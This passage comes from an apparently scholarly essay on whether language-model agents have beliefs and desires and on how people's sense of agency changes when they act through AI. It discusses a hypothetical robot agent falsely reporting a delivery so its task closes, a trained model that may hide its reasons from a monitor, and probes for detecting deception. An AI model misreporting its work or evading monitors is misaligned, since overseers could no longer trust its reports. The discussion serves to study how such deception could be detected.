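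Prediction failed most clearly when weaker models had to apply a stated rule. GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the strongest models in the experiment, stayed close to the thresholds in its instructions. Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 32B departed from them by amounts that varied with the framing. Models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision without one. Smolin and Wilder point out that risk aversion could explain this, in which case the framing affected the models' goals and not their beliefs.

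The figures may also overstate how well some models did, because the researchers kept only the cases where a model gave all 16 answers in a readable form. For Llama 3.1 70B, that was 63 per cent of the Werewolf cases.

A separate experiment tested whether a belief belongs to a model in general or to one run of it. The researchers had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about each case five times, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. Answers from one run helped to predict another run on the same case, but usually less well than that other run's own answers.

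This is good evidence that a capable model's answers fit together as if they came from one estimate. It is weaker evidence about language-model agents, because each question required a single decision, without tools or a long series of actions. The prompts also supplied most of the goals, so the experiment tested beliefs much more than desires.

### Representations and dispositions to act

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) conclude with some confidence that language models have internal states that represent the world. They call the evidence inconclusive on whether the models have stable dispositions to act.

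Their main example of representation is Othello-GPT, a model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the board or the rules. The researchers then trained a probe, a small program that reads a network's internal activity, to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. It was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time, which showed that the model's activity contained this information. To test whether the model used it, the researchers edited the activity for particular squares, and the model's predicted moves changed to suit the edited board.

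Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models' representations meet three further conditions that philosophers have proposed: they take part in something like ordinary reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and have been shaped by a process of selection, in this case training. For the condition about structure, they cite an experiment in which GPT-3 saw a few examples of northerly and easterly positions in a grid of numbers and could then name southerly and westerly ones. Although GPT-3 had learned from text alone, the relations between its direction words matched those between real directions.

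Their confidence is better justified for board games than for the real world. They acknowledge that Othello-GPT seems to rely partly on a collection of rules of thumb. Millière and Buckner consider it more controversial whether models trained on ordinary text similarly use structures that match the real world.

Beliefs and desires have to guide action, so a system that only represents things has neither. Goldstein and Levinstein find the most striking evidence of such guidance in coding agents, which can divide a large job into parts, write a plan, run tests and change the plan when a test fails. Such an agent can naturally be described as wanting to satisfy the user's specification and having beliefs about the code. This description is open to doubt because the user set the goal and the agent often starts each session with no memory of the last. Its behaviour also depends on influences including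 training, standing instructions and the user's request, which may not add up to one coherent set of desires.

Some regard instability as potentially the most serious problem, because a small change in a prompt's wording can change what a model does. One reply is that every conversation creates a separate agent. On this view, an agent playing chess wants to win and has no interest in the poem that another agent is writing. This fits the finding that beliefs vary between runs, but attributing beliefs is less useful if the observer has to start again with each conversation.

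The other reply is that one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains the varied behaviour, and that what a model says may differ from what it believes. Pleasing the user is too vague a goal to predict much, since almost any answer might please somebody. To test the idea, someone would have to say in advance which answers would please a particular user and then check whether the model gave them.

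### Planning a party

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, reach a firmer conclusion about language-model agents. They discuss the agents in Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each agent has a written backstory and a file of observations. A language model picks out the important memories, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day. One agent, whose backstory included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, invited every resident, asked what activities they would like and used their answers in its planning.

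Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that such an agent has beliefs and desires on most of the standard theories:

- On dispositional theories, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The agent was disposed to do what would make the party a success.
- On interpretationist theories, which include the third-personal view, the agent has a desire if attributing it makes good sense of its behaviour. Without the party, there would be little to connect its many conversations.
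- On representational theories such as Fodor's, beliefs and desires are internal states that have meaning and cause behaviour in the ways that folk psychology describes. The sentences in the agent's file have meanings, and they affect what it does.

Some theories of belief and desire may rule out language-model agents. On one theory, to want something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be happening, so an agent without experience would want nothing. Another defines beliefs by how the human mind works, which may exclude machines organised differently. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel includes dispositions to have experiences in his account of belief, but would allow that a machine without those dispositions could be a borderline believer.

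The argument shows that few of these theories exclude language-model agents in principle. It is less convincing evidence that a particular agent has a desire. A "You desire" line in a file is a label, like the name of a data structure in a BDI program, and it is evidence of a desire only if the model keeps acting on it. In the party example the agent did keep acting on its written goal, but agents in other experiments drifted from theirs.

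On some theories, having a desire also takes more than pursuing a goal. On Patrick Butlin's account, as Millière and Buckner describe it, a system must use its goals in practical reasoning and acquire a coherent set of them through learning. Most language-model agents get their goals from designers, so they would not meet the learning requirement even if they pursued those goals reliably.

### Whether there is one agent to predict

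An observer who attributes a belief to an agent on Monday can test that attribution on Tuesday only if the agent is still the same one. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that language-model agents often fail this requirement. They hold that an agent must be distinguishable from its surroundings, continue through a single run, persist from one run to another, and have consistent properties and aims. They identify four features of language models that make these conditions hard to meet. The table illustrates these features with a delivery robot controlled by a language model.

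| Feature | What it means | Possible effect on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Statelessness | The model keeps no record between calls | It breaks a promise to Ms Lee because the promise is no longer in the prompt |
| Randomness | The same prompt can lead to different outputs | It waits at a barrier one day and turns round at the same barrier the next |
| Sensitivity to wording | Small changes in a prompt can have large effects | It treats "by noon" as a firm limit but "before lunch" as a suggestion |
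| Dependence on language | The model receives descriptions of things | A badly worded sensor message makes an open corridor seem shut |

Perrier and Bennett conclude that language-model agents struggle to satisfy any of the usual criteria of agency. They don't oppose using these agents, but they want developers to measure how stable an agent's identity is before, during and after deployment.

Some of the four features are less damaging than others. A person with severe memory loss can pursue a goal with the help of a notebook, and files in the harness can help a language model in the same way. Perrier and Bennett reply that the agent's persistence then depends on whoever selects and summarises the text. That is true, but it is a reason to treat the model and its harness as a single agent and to test them together.

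The 16-question experiment also bears on Perrier and Bennett's argument. Smolin and Wilder left randomness in text generation switched on and could still predict the best models well. Equivalent framings of a question made little difference to the strongest model's answers. But the experiment used only three framings of a yes-or-no choice, and the messages an agent reads in a day are much more varied. Perrier and Bennett's list is therefore more useful as a guide to what to test than as proof that no language-model agent has stable goals.

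### Two unknowns

Even a perfectly stable agent may be hard to interpret. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which knowing two often lets an observer work out the third. For example, if a dog scratches at a cupboard and its owner knows that dogs want food, she can infer that it believes there is food inside. If she instead knew what it believed, she could infer what it wanted.

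Observers of an animal can usually assume it has one of a few drives, such as feeding, fleeing, fighting or mating, but nobody has a similar list for language models. Training adjusts a model to reduce its errors, but that doesn't show that the model wants to reduce them. Evolution similarly favours animals that leave more descendants, yet a dog scratching at a cupboard isn't thinking about descendants. Smith and colleagues conclude that observers of a language model are often uncertain about both its goals and its beliefs, so its behaviour alone doesn't determine either, a problem philosophers call underdetermination. The formal measures of goal-directedness don't remove this problem, because their results depend on which goals and beliefs the observer allows.

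It is harder to tell when a chatbot is acting against its words than when a person is. If a man says that a shop is shut and then sets off to buy bread there, that is evidence he didn't believe what he said. A chatbot that contradicts itself has only produced two pieces of text, and it isn't obvious which one reflects its belief. Agents with tools are easier to interpret because their actions can conflict with their reports.

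Sometimes an observer should doubt whether any belief or desire is involved. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that Farquhar and colleagues trained to summarise loan applications for a second copy of the model, which made the decisions. The training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model came to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups in more critical language. It might have been planning to hide its reasons from the monitor, or just have acquired a habit of writing harshly about some applicants. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely because the task was so narrow, but they say only further investigation could tell.

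### A parcel outside a locked room

Suppose a language-model agent controls the delivery robot. The robot puts a parcel down outside Ms Lee's room, and the tool returns the message "Drop-off complete. Recipient not detected." The agent reports, "I've delivered the parcel to Ms Lee." At least two pairs of belief and desire fit this report:

- **Honest mistake:** the agent believes that Ms Lee has the parcel, and it wants to report what happened.
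- **False report:** the agent believes that she doesn't have it, and it wants the office system to close the task, which happens only after a successful delivery.

More reports of the same kind wouldn't distinguish these explanations. An experimenter has to change the situation so that the explanations lead to different predictions, and should change the evidence and the incentive one at a time.

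| Change | Prediction if it was an honest mistake | Prediction if it was a false report |
|---|---|---|
| The message now says "Parcel left in corridor. Ms Lee has not received it." | The agent reports that she hasn't received it | The agent still reports a delivery |
| The original message stays, but the system closes the task after any report | The agent still reports a delivery | The agent no longer has a reason to report a delivery |

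If the agent changes its report after the clearer message but not after the change of incentive, the honest mistake is the better explanation. The opposite results would favour the false report. The test would need many repetitions, since a single answer might be due to chance.

The results could still be misleading. If the agent reports a delivery despite the clearer message, it may not have taken the message into account. The experimenter could check this by giving another copy of the agent the same record and asking it where to send a colleague to collect the parcel. But Smith and colleagues warn that a new prompt can change a model's beliefs or lead it to play a role. An agent that reads about a suspicious manager and a missing parcel might continue the text as a story about a dishonest robot, in which case the experimenter's prompt would have caused the behaviour she was trying to explain.

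She could also read the reasoning the agent generated before its report. Smith and colleagues think this is useful with present models, which usually plan a complicated deception in writing before carrying it out. But Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the content of such reasoning can have surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer is correct. Asking the agent afterwards isn't a safe substitute either, because introspection was so unreliable in the experiments with injected concepts.

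Some differences between beliefs may be too fine for any test. Someone who says he left his keycard at home may believe that it is on the bed, in a coat pocket or just somewhere in the house. Smith and colleagues doubt that there is always a deeper fact about which of these he believes. The same may be true of an agent's idea of "delivered". But an experimenter can observe whether the agent would send someone to the corridor to collect the parcel, and that difference matters.

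### What internal activity adds

A probe could in principle separate the two explanations without changing the prompt. If the agent's internal activity represented Ms Lee as having the parcel when the agent wrote the report, that would be evidence for an honest mistake. The experimenter would also have to show that the agent used this information, by editing the activity and seeing whether the report changed.

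Millière and Buckner explain how researchers can use such a method to trace an error to a wrong representation. Suppose a model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "is" instead of "are". Using a probe, a researcher may find that the model has represented the subject as singular. If the researcher changes only that representation to plural and the model then generates "are", this is good but not conclusive evidence that the wrong representation caused the mistake.

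Doing the same for belief is much harder. Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested probes meant to detect whether a model represented a statement as true. After training on a set of statements, the probes did worse than chance on the negations of those statements. They may have learned to recognise something that often accompanies truth, such as being the kind of simple sentence that appears in Wikipedia. Levinstein and Herrmann therefore propose that, besides being accurate, a belief-like state should fit logically with others, be readable in the same way across subjects, and guide what the model produces.

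To train and test a probe for deception, researchers also need examples that they can confidently label as honest or deceptive. To label the report about Ms Lee's parcel, they would already have to know what the agent believed and wanted. Smith and colleagues think the shortage of reliable examples is the main obstacle to building detectors of strategic deception.

Researchers have had some success in finding plans in language models. Goldstein and Levinstein describe work that traced the steps between Claude 3.5 Haiku's input and output. When the model wrote rhyming poetry, it represented possible rhyming words before writing the line that would end with one of them. This is some evidence of a short-term plan, which is closer to an intention than to a lasting desire.

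An agent might not represent its lasting goals separately, as Dennett's reply to Fodor about beliefs suggests. Smith and colleagues raise a similar possibility for deception, using the example of a chess program that often makes discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside so that another can attack. An opponent can learn to expect these moves, although the program may have no representation of "discovered attack" and may find each one through ordinary search. If an agent's goals are like this, a researcher could search its internal activity for them without success, even though an observer could still use them to predict its behaviour.

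## How acting through an AI system changes a person's sense of agency

Suppose a woman types "Take this to Ms Lee by noon" to a robot controlled by a language model, and the robot delivers the parcel and reports that it has done so. The woman has acted too. She wanted the result and her instruction led to it, so an observer can easily explain what she did by her beliefs and desires. But she didn't carry the parcel, choose the route or see it arrive, and from her own standpoint she may or may not feel that the delivery was her doing. Psychologists use "sense of agency" to mean a person's feeling or judgement that they control an action and, through it, its effects.

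### Feeling and judgement

A person has the feeling of agency while acting, without reflecting on it. Someone who presses a switch and sees the light come on doesn't ask who did it, and she will probably notice the feeling only if the light stays off. The judgement of agency is a conclusion she reaches afterwards, from whatever evidence she has. If a lamp across the room comes on just as she presses an unfamiliar switch, she may press it again before deciding whether she turned the lamp on.

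People can feel that they are controlling an action even when they know they are not. Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, describe a 2004 experiment in which participants kept their arms at their sides while someone behind them reached forward through the sleeves of their smock. The participants reported some control over the other person's arms, particularly when they heard an instruction before each movement. Presumably none of them would have concluded, on reflection, that they were moving the arms.

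*Forced Yet Free* (Toida, 2026), a theoretical paper, also separates agency over a decision, over a bodily action and over an outcome. Someone who picks up a cup because an experimenter told her to may feel in full control of her hand without feeling that the choice was hers. In the parcel example, the woman made the decision, but the robot carried out the movement.

### The comparator model

One of the main explanations of the feeling is the comparator model. Suppose a man is steering a robot arm with a joystick:

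1. He forms an intention, such as moving the arm to the left.
2. His brain sends a command to his hand and uses the same command to predict what he will see and feel.
3. He observes what the robot arm does.
4. His brain compares the prediction with the observation. If they match, the movement feels like his own doing. If he notices a mismatch, the feeling weakens.

Toida cites a 1999 experiment that fits this model. People moved one hand, and two robotic arms transmitted the movement to the palm of the other hand. The touch felt more intense as the experimenters increased the mismatch in time or space between it and the movement. This suggests that the brain partly cancels sensations it has predicted.

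The feeling of agency also depends on things other than whether the result matches what the person expected. Toida reports that people feel more agency when selecting an action comes easily to them, and less when they fail to reach their goal, even if their movements are nearly identical. The comparison model also explains control through a joystick better than control through instructions. Someone who asks a language-model agent to draft a letter has only a vague expectation of the wording, so they have little to compare with the draft.

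### Intentional binding

Asking people whether they felt in control mostly measures their judgement, so psychologists wanted an indirect measure of the feeling itself. Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras (2002), in *Voluntary action and conscious awareness*, had nine people watch a clock hand, as in Libet's experiment, and report when events happened. In one condition, they pressed a key whenever they liked and heard a tone 250 milliseconds later. In another, magnetic stimulation of the brain made their hand twitch before the tone. In a third, the stimulator clicked without moving the hand.

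The table compares the reported times with those for the same events on their own. The last column follows from the other two.

| Event before the tone | Shift of that event | Shift of the tone | Change in the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary key press | 15 ms later | 46 ms earlier | 61 ms shorter |
| Involuntary twitch | 27 ms earlier | 31 ms later | 58 ms longer |
| Click only | 7 ms earlier | 8 ms earlier | 1 ms shorter |

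Haggard and colleagues called the shortening of the perceived interval between a voluntary action and its effect "intentional binding". In a second experiment, with 12 people, binding weakened as the delay between the action and the tone grew. When the delay was the same throughout a block of trials, the tone seemed to come 97 milliseconds early after a delay of 250 milliseconds, 35 early after 450, and 11 early after 650. When the delay varied unpredictably, the tone seemed only 32 milliseconds early at the shortest delay and not early at all at the other two.

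In many later experiments, people estimate the interval directly instead of using a clock. Researchers treat a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger feeling of agency.

### Whether binding measures agency

The interval might instead seem shorter because people believe that one event caused the other. Buehner tested this in *Understanding the Past, Predicting the Future* (2012) and found binding with mechanical causes as well as intentional actions. In an experiment described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Causation Warps Our Perception of Time*, people expected a flash to come earlier when they or a machine caused it than when nothing did, with no significant difference between the two causes.

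Attempts to settle the dispute have given conflicting results. In 2019, Suzuki and colleagues found equally strong binding in virtual reality whether people pressed a button or watched a virtual hand press it. Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, suspected that people had drifted towards average answers because short and long intervals came in random order. They presented each length in a separate block, and the average estimates of 26 people were 271 milliseconds when they pressed the button themselves, 308 when it moved on its own, and 335 when a virtual hand pressed it. But they still found stronger binding for people's own actions when they returned to random order, so the order doesn't explain why Suzuki and colleagues found no difference.

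The same year, however, Kong and colleagues argued in *No evidence in favor of the existence of “intentional” binding* (2024) that earlier experiments had confused intention with other possible causes of the effect. Attention may be one such cause, since Cao found in *A spatial-attentional mechanism underlies action-related distortions of time judgment* that it influences binding.

Tanaka's *Evaluating the Bayesian causal inference model of intentional binding through computational modeling* (2024) examines an account that could reconcile some of these findings. On this account, the brain combines its uncertain estimates of when two events happened with a belief about whether they share a cause, and the stronger the belief, the closer together the events seem. People usually have good reason to think their own actions cause what follows, so binding would often accompany agency without being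 a direct measure of it. Toida also cites a study in which giving people a choice of action changed their ratings of agency but not the binding. Binding is therefore useful supporting evidence about the feeling of agency, but it isn't sufficient on its own.

### Giving an instruction to a computer

Didion and colleagues used both kinds of measure to study people who instruct a computer that then acts for them. In their first experiment, 36 people took part online, and the analysis included 35. Each trial had four events:

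1. The participant pressed a key.
2. The computer beeped.
3. A synthetic voice said "up", "down", "left" or "right".
4. A square on the screen moved in that direction.

In the specific condition, the participant chose the direction with an arrow key and the voice repeated it. In the general condition, she pressed the space bar and the computer chose the direction at random. After each of the 120 trials, she estimated one of the three intervals between events.

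People underestimated the interval between the key press and the beep, and overestimated the interval between the voice and the movement. Their estimates of the interval between the beep and the voice were not reliably too long or too short. Choosing the direction made no difference to any of these estimates.

Didion and colleagues ran the second experiment with 50 participants and included 47 in the analysis. They removed the beep and replaced the square with a ghost that moved left or right to gain or lose ten points. People who could choose the direction chose the one that gained points in 99.23 per cent of trials, so they were clearly paying attention. After every 18 trials, they also rated how much they had caused the ghost to move, from 0 ("I did not cause the movement") to 4 ("It was me who caused the movement").

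| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Interval from key press to voice | About 42 ms too short |
| Interval from voice to ghost's movement | About 31 ms too long, not reliably different from zero |
| Rating when the person chose the direction | Mostly high |
| Rating when the computer chose the direction | Mostly low, whether the ghost gained or lost points |

Again, choosing the direction affected the ratings but not the estimated intervals. Didion and colleagues conclude that people feel agency over the computer's first response to an instruction but not over the final outcome. People can still judge that they caused the outcome if it matters to them and their instruction was specific.

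The conclusion about judgement is better supported than the one about feeling. The errors in the table are what remained after a regression removed the effect of the interval's real length, so they average zero over all the trials. If one of the two intervals comes out too short, the other has to come out too long. The experiment is therefore better evidence of a difference between the intervals than of binding being present in one and absent in the other. However, Didion and colleagues report that uncorrected errors gave a similar pattern in the first experiment. The intervals also began with different events, a key press and a spoken word, which may affect how long they seem.

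The pattern resembles earlier findings about people who instruct other people. In a 2014 experiment by Pfister and colleagues, one person's key press prompted another person to press a key. The leader showed binding for the follower's action, but neither showed it for the result. Didion and colleagues acknowledge that a simple game may not predict how people experience remote surgery or a personal software agent.

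### Autopilots and robot arms

In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) tested what happens when a machine gradually takes over more of a task. Thirteen people with no particular expertise in flying supervised a simulated aircraft and had to avoid other traffic. The computer always detected the danger, but its share of the remaining work varied.

| Level of automation | Chooses the new heading | Enters it | Presses the button to carry it out |
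|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Person | Person | Person |
| Second | Computer | Person | Person |
| Third | Computer | Computer | Person |
| Full | Computer | Computer | Computer |

With each increase in automation, people estimated a longer delay between the command and the message showing whether it had worked, and gave lower ratings of how far they had caused the manoeuvre. The correlation between the two measures within each participant averaged −0.84. This is strong, but it comes from only four levels of automation per person, and any two measures that change steadily with automation would correlate. The delay may also have seemed longer because people had less to do.

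At the lowest three levels, people pressed the same button at the end, so the press can't explain why their sense of agency fell. What they did before pressing seems to matter.

The way people give a command may matter too. Didion and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Limerick, Moore and Coyle, which found evidence that speaking to a computer weakens the sense of agency. If so, a voice assistant that acts on a person's behalf may weaken it through both the spoken command and the delegation, though the combined effect may not equal the sum of the two.

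Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, studied a task in which person and machine steer at the same time. Twenty-four people used a joystick to guide a robot arm towards an object, while a program mixed their commands with its own:

direction of movement = α × robot's command + (1 − α) × person's command

When α is 0, the person steers alone. When α is 1, the robot determines the direction but moves only while the person is using the joystick. As α rose, participants' ratings of agency fell and the robot's path usually became shorter. Across all trials, longer paths went with higher agency ratings (a correlation of 0.52).

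Collier and colleagues suggest tracking the loss of agency by the angle between the person's command and the robot arm's movement. This angle corresponds to the mismatch in the comparator model. Suppose a man pushes the joystick straight ahead while the program commands an equally fast movement to the left. The arm departs from his command by about 18 degrees if α is 0.25, 45 degrees if it is 0.5, and about 72 degrees if it is 0.75. In the experiment, the average angle tended to be larger when people rated their agency low.

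When participants could set α with a dial, they chose a value at or near 0.5 in about 54 per cent of 192 trials, near 1 in about 20 per cent, and 0 in about 5 per cent. This is weak evidence that most people prefer equal shares, because the dial started at 0.5 and participants did not move it while the arm was in use in two-thirds of the trials.

More automation can strengthen the sense of agency rather than weaken it. Collier and colleagues cite several studies in which it did, including one from 2017 in which people took credit for an improvement that came from assistance they knew they were getting. This is probably because the help brought about what people were already trying to do, so they noticed success and little mismatch between what they intended and what happened.

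### Writing and choosing with AI

In research on writing, *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (2026) distinguishes the sense of agency from ownership, the feeling that a piece of work is one's own, because people may feel that a work reflects their taste without feeling that they produced it. Draxler and colleagues, cited in *Vibe Interventions* (2026), found that people felt more ownership of generated text when they had more influence over it, but not when a system merely personalised it for them.

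Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026), in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, asked people to describe one task they had done with AI that felt like their own and one that did not. People disowned work when they had only approved the AI's suggestions, but felt ownership when they had led the work, revised it repeatedly or rewritten it. Some reported high ownership of things they could not have made without AI, because the idea was theirs. People felt less ownership when they didn't understand the result, which may matter for programmers who accept code they can't follow. Participants chose and explained their own examples, so the study is more useful for identifying possible causes than for establishing them.

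Writers also differ in what makes them feel in control. In *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025), some participants attributed their control to their direct interaction with the AI, and one compared the role to that of a senior partner or editor. Participants in *From Use to Oversight* (2026) felt in control partly because they could write their own text and the assistant did not nudge them.

People don't always notice when something has influenced their choice. Toida discusses forcing, the techniques magicians use to steer a spectator towards a particular card while the choice still feels free. In experiments with several of these techniques, people kept their sense of free choice. An AI system that recommends flights could have a similar effect through the order of its suggestions or the option it preselects. The traveller presses the button and gets the flight she selected. Because the outcome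 matches her action, comparing the two gives her no clue that the list influenced her decision.

### Design choices

A designer who wants people to regard the results as their own should leave them the choices that most affect the outcome. Didion and colleagues' participants claimed the ghost's movement as their own when they had chosen its direction, and Berberian and colleagues' participants lost some of their sense of agency as soon as the computer chose the heading. The woman with the parcel could choose the recipient, the deadline and what happens if the room is locked, and leave the route to the robot. If she says "Take this to Ms Lee by noon, and bring it back if her room is locked", she chooses more of the outcome than if she says "Deal with this".

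Asking a person to confirm an AI agent's decision at the end is a poor substitute for letting them choose. People who only approved suggestions did not see the work as their own, and people who only pressed an autopilot's button felt less responsible for the manoeuvre. It is probably better for the agent to offer real alternatives before it has decided. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* describes an experiment in which people had a stronger sense of agency when they had more actions to choose from.

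Didion and colleagues recommend adding some friction, a deliberate obstacle that makes people stop and consider their responsibility, but they did not test this. If a program asks for approval too often, say fifty times a day, clicking "yes" may become the kind of routine that Norman and Shallice thought could run without attention. A designer could have the program ask only before actions that are expensive or hard to reverse.

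Fast and predictable responses should help, since binding weakened with longer and less predictable delays. But the delays in these experiments lasted at most 2.25 seconds, and a language-model agent may work for hours. Berberian and colleagues also found that the level of automation did not significantly affect the estimates at their shortest delay, 0.75 seconds, so the best delay may depend on the task. An agent can at least acknowledge an instruction immediately, restate what it is about to do and report when it finishes each stage. The user then knows what to expect and can compare it with what happens. A robot's legible motion helps a user watching it in the same way.

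It is harder to decide whether to make help visible. Collier and colleagues' participants could usually tell two levels of assistance apart once α differed by about 0.2, so a system might preserve users' feeling of control by keeping its corrections too small to notice. But users would misjudge their own skill, and might discover this only when the assistance failed. The 2017 study suggests that designers don't need to hide the help, because people can know about it and still take credit for the result.

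### Feeling in control and being in control

These choices sometimes involve a trade-off between performance and the sense of agency. In Collier and colleagues' experiment, the robot's command always pointed along the shortest path, so a measure based on path length was bound to favour more assistance. The trade-off isn't inevitable, since some trials with a high α combined a nearly ideal path with a rating of agency above the middle of the scale. But it can matter to people who depend on such machines. In a three-week study that Collier and colleagues cite, people with spinal cord injuries were on average more satisfied with steering a robot arm by hand than with full automation, although automation took much less effort.

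For an air traffic controller or a surgeon, the result matters more to other people, so a designer may have to accept a weaker feeling of control in exchange for fewer accidents. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions*, a 2014 review, describes this balance as particularly important where a human supervisor is held responsible for failures. But a stronger feeling of agency does not make it fair to blame the supervisor unless she can also affect what happens.

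A person controls an outcome to the extent that choosing differently would change it and that she knows enough to choose well. She can feel more or less in control than she is. Didion and colleagues mention gamblers who bet more when they initiate the bet themselves, although the odds are the same. The woman who sent Ms Lee the parcel may feel nothing when it arrives, but Ms Lee has it only because the woman gave the instruction, and she could have sent it elsewhere.

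A designer can therefore test control without asking users how they feel. If the woman presses "stop", the robot should stop, and if she changes the recipient, the parcel should go to someone else. Asking her might not reveal that the "stop" button is disconnected, because she could feel just as much in control until she needed it.

Even a user with working controls depends on the agent to carry out her instructions. Anscombe describes a man who directs a building project without seeing it, and he depends on his workers in much the same way. Because the agent may drift from its task, the user has to check the result before she can be sure what she has done.
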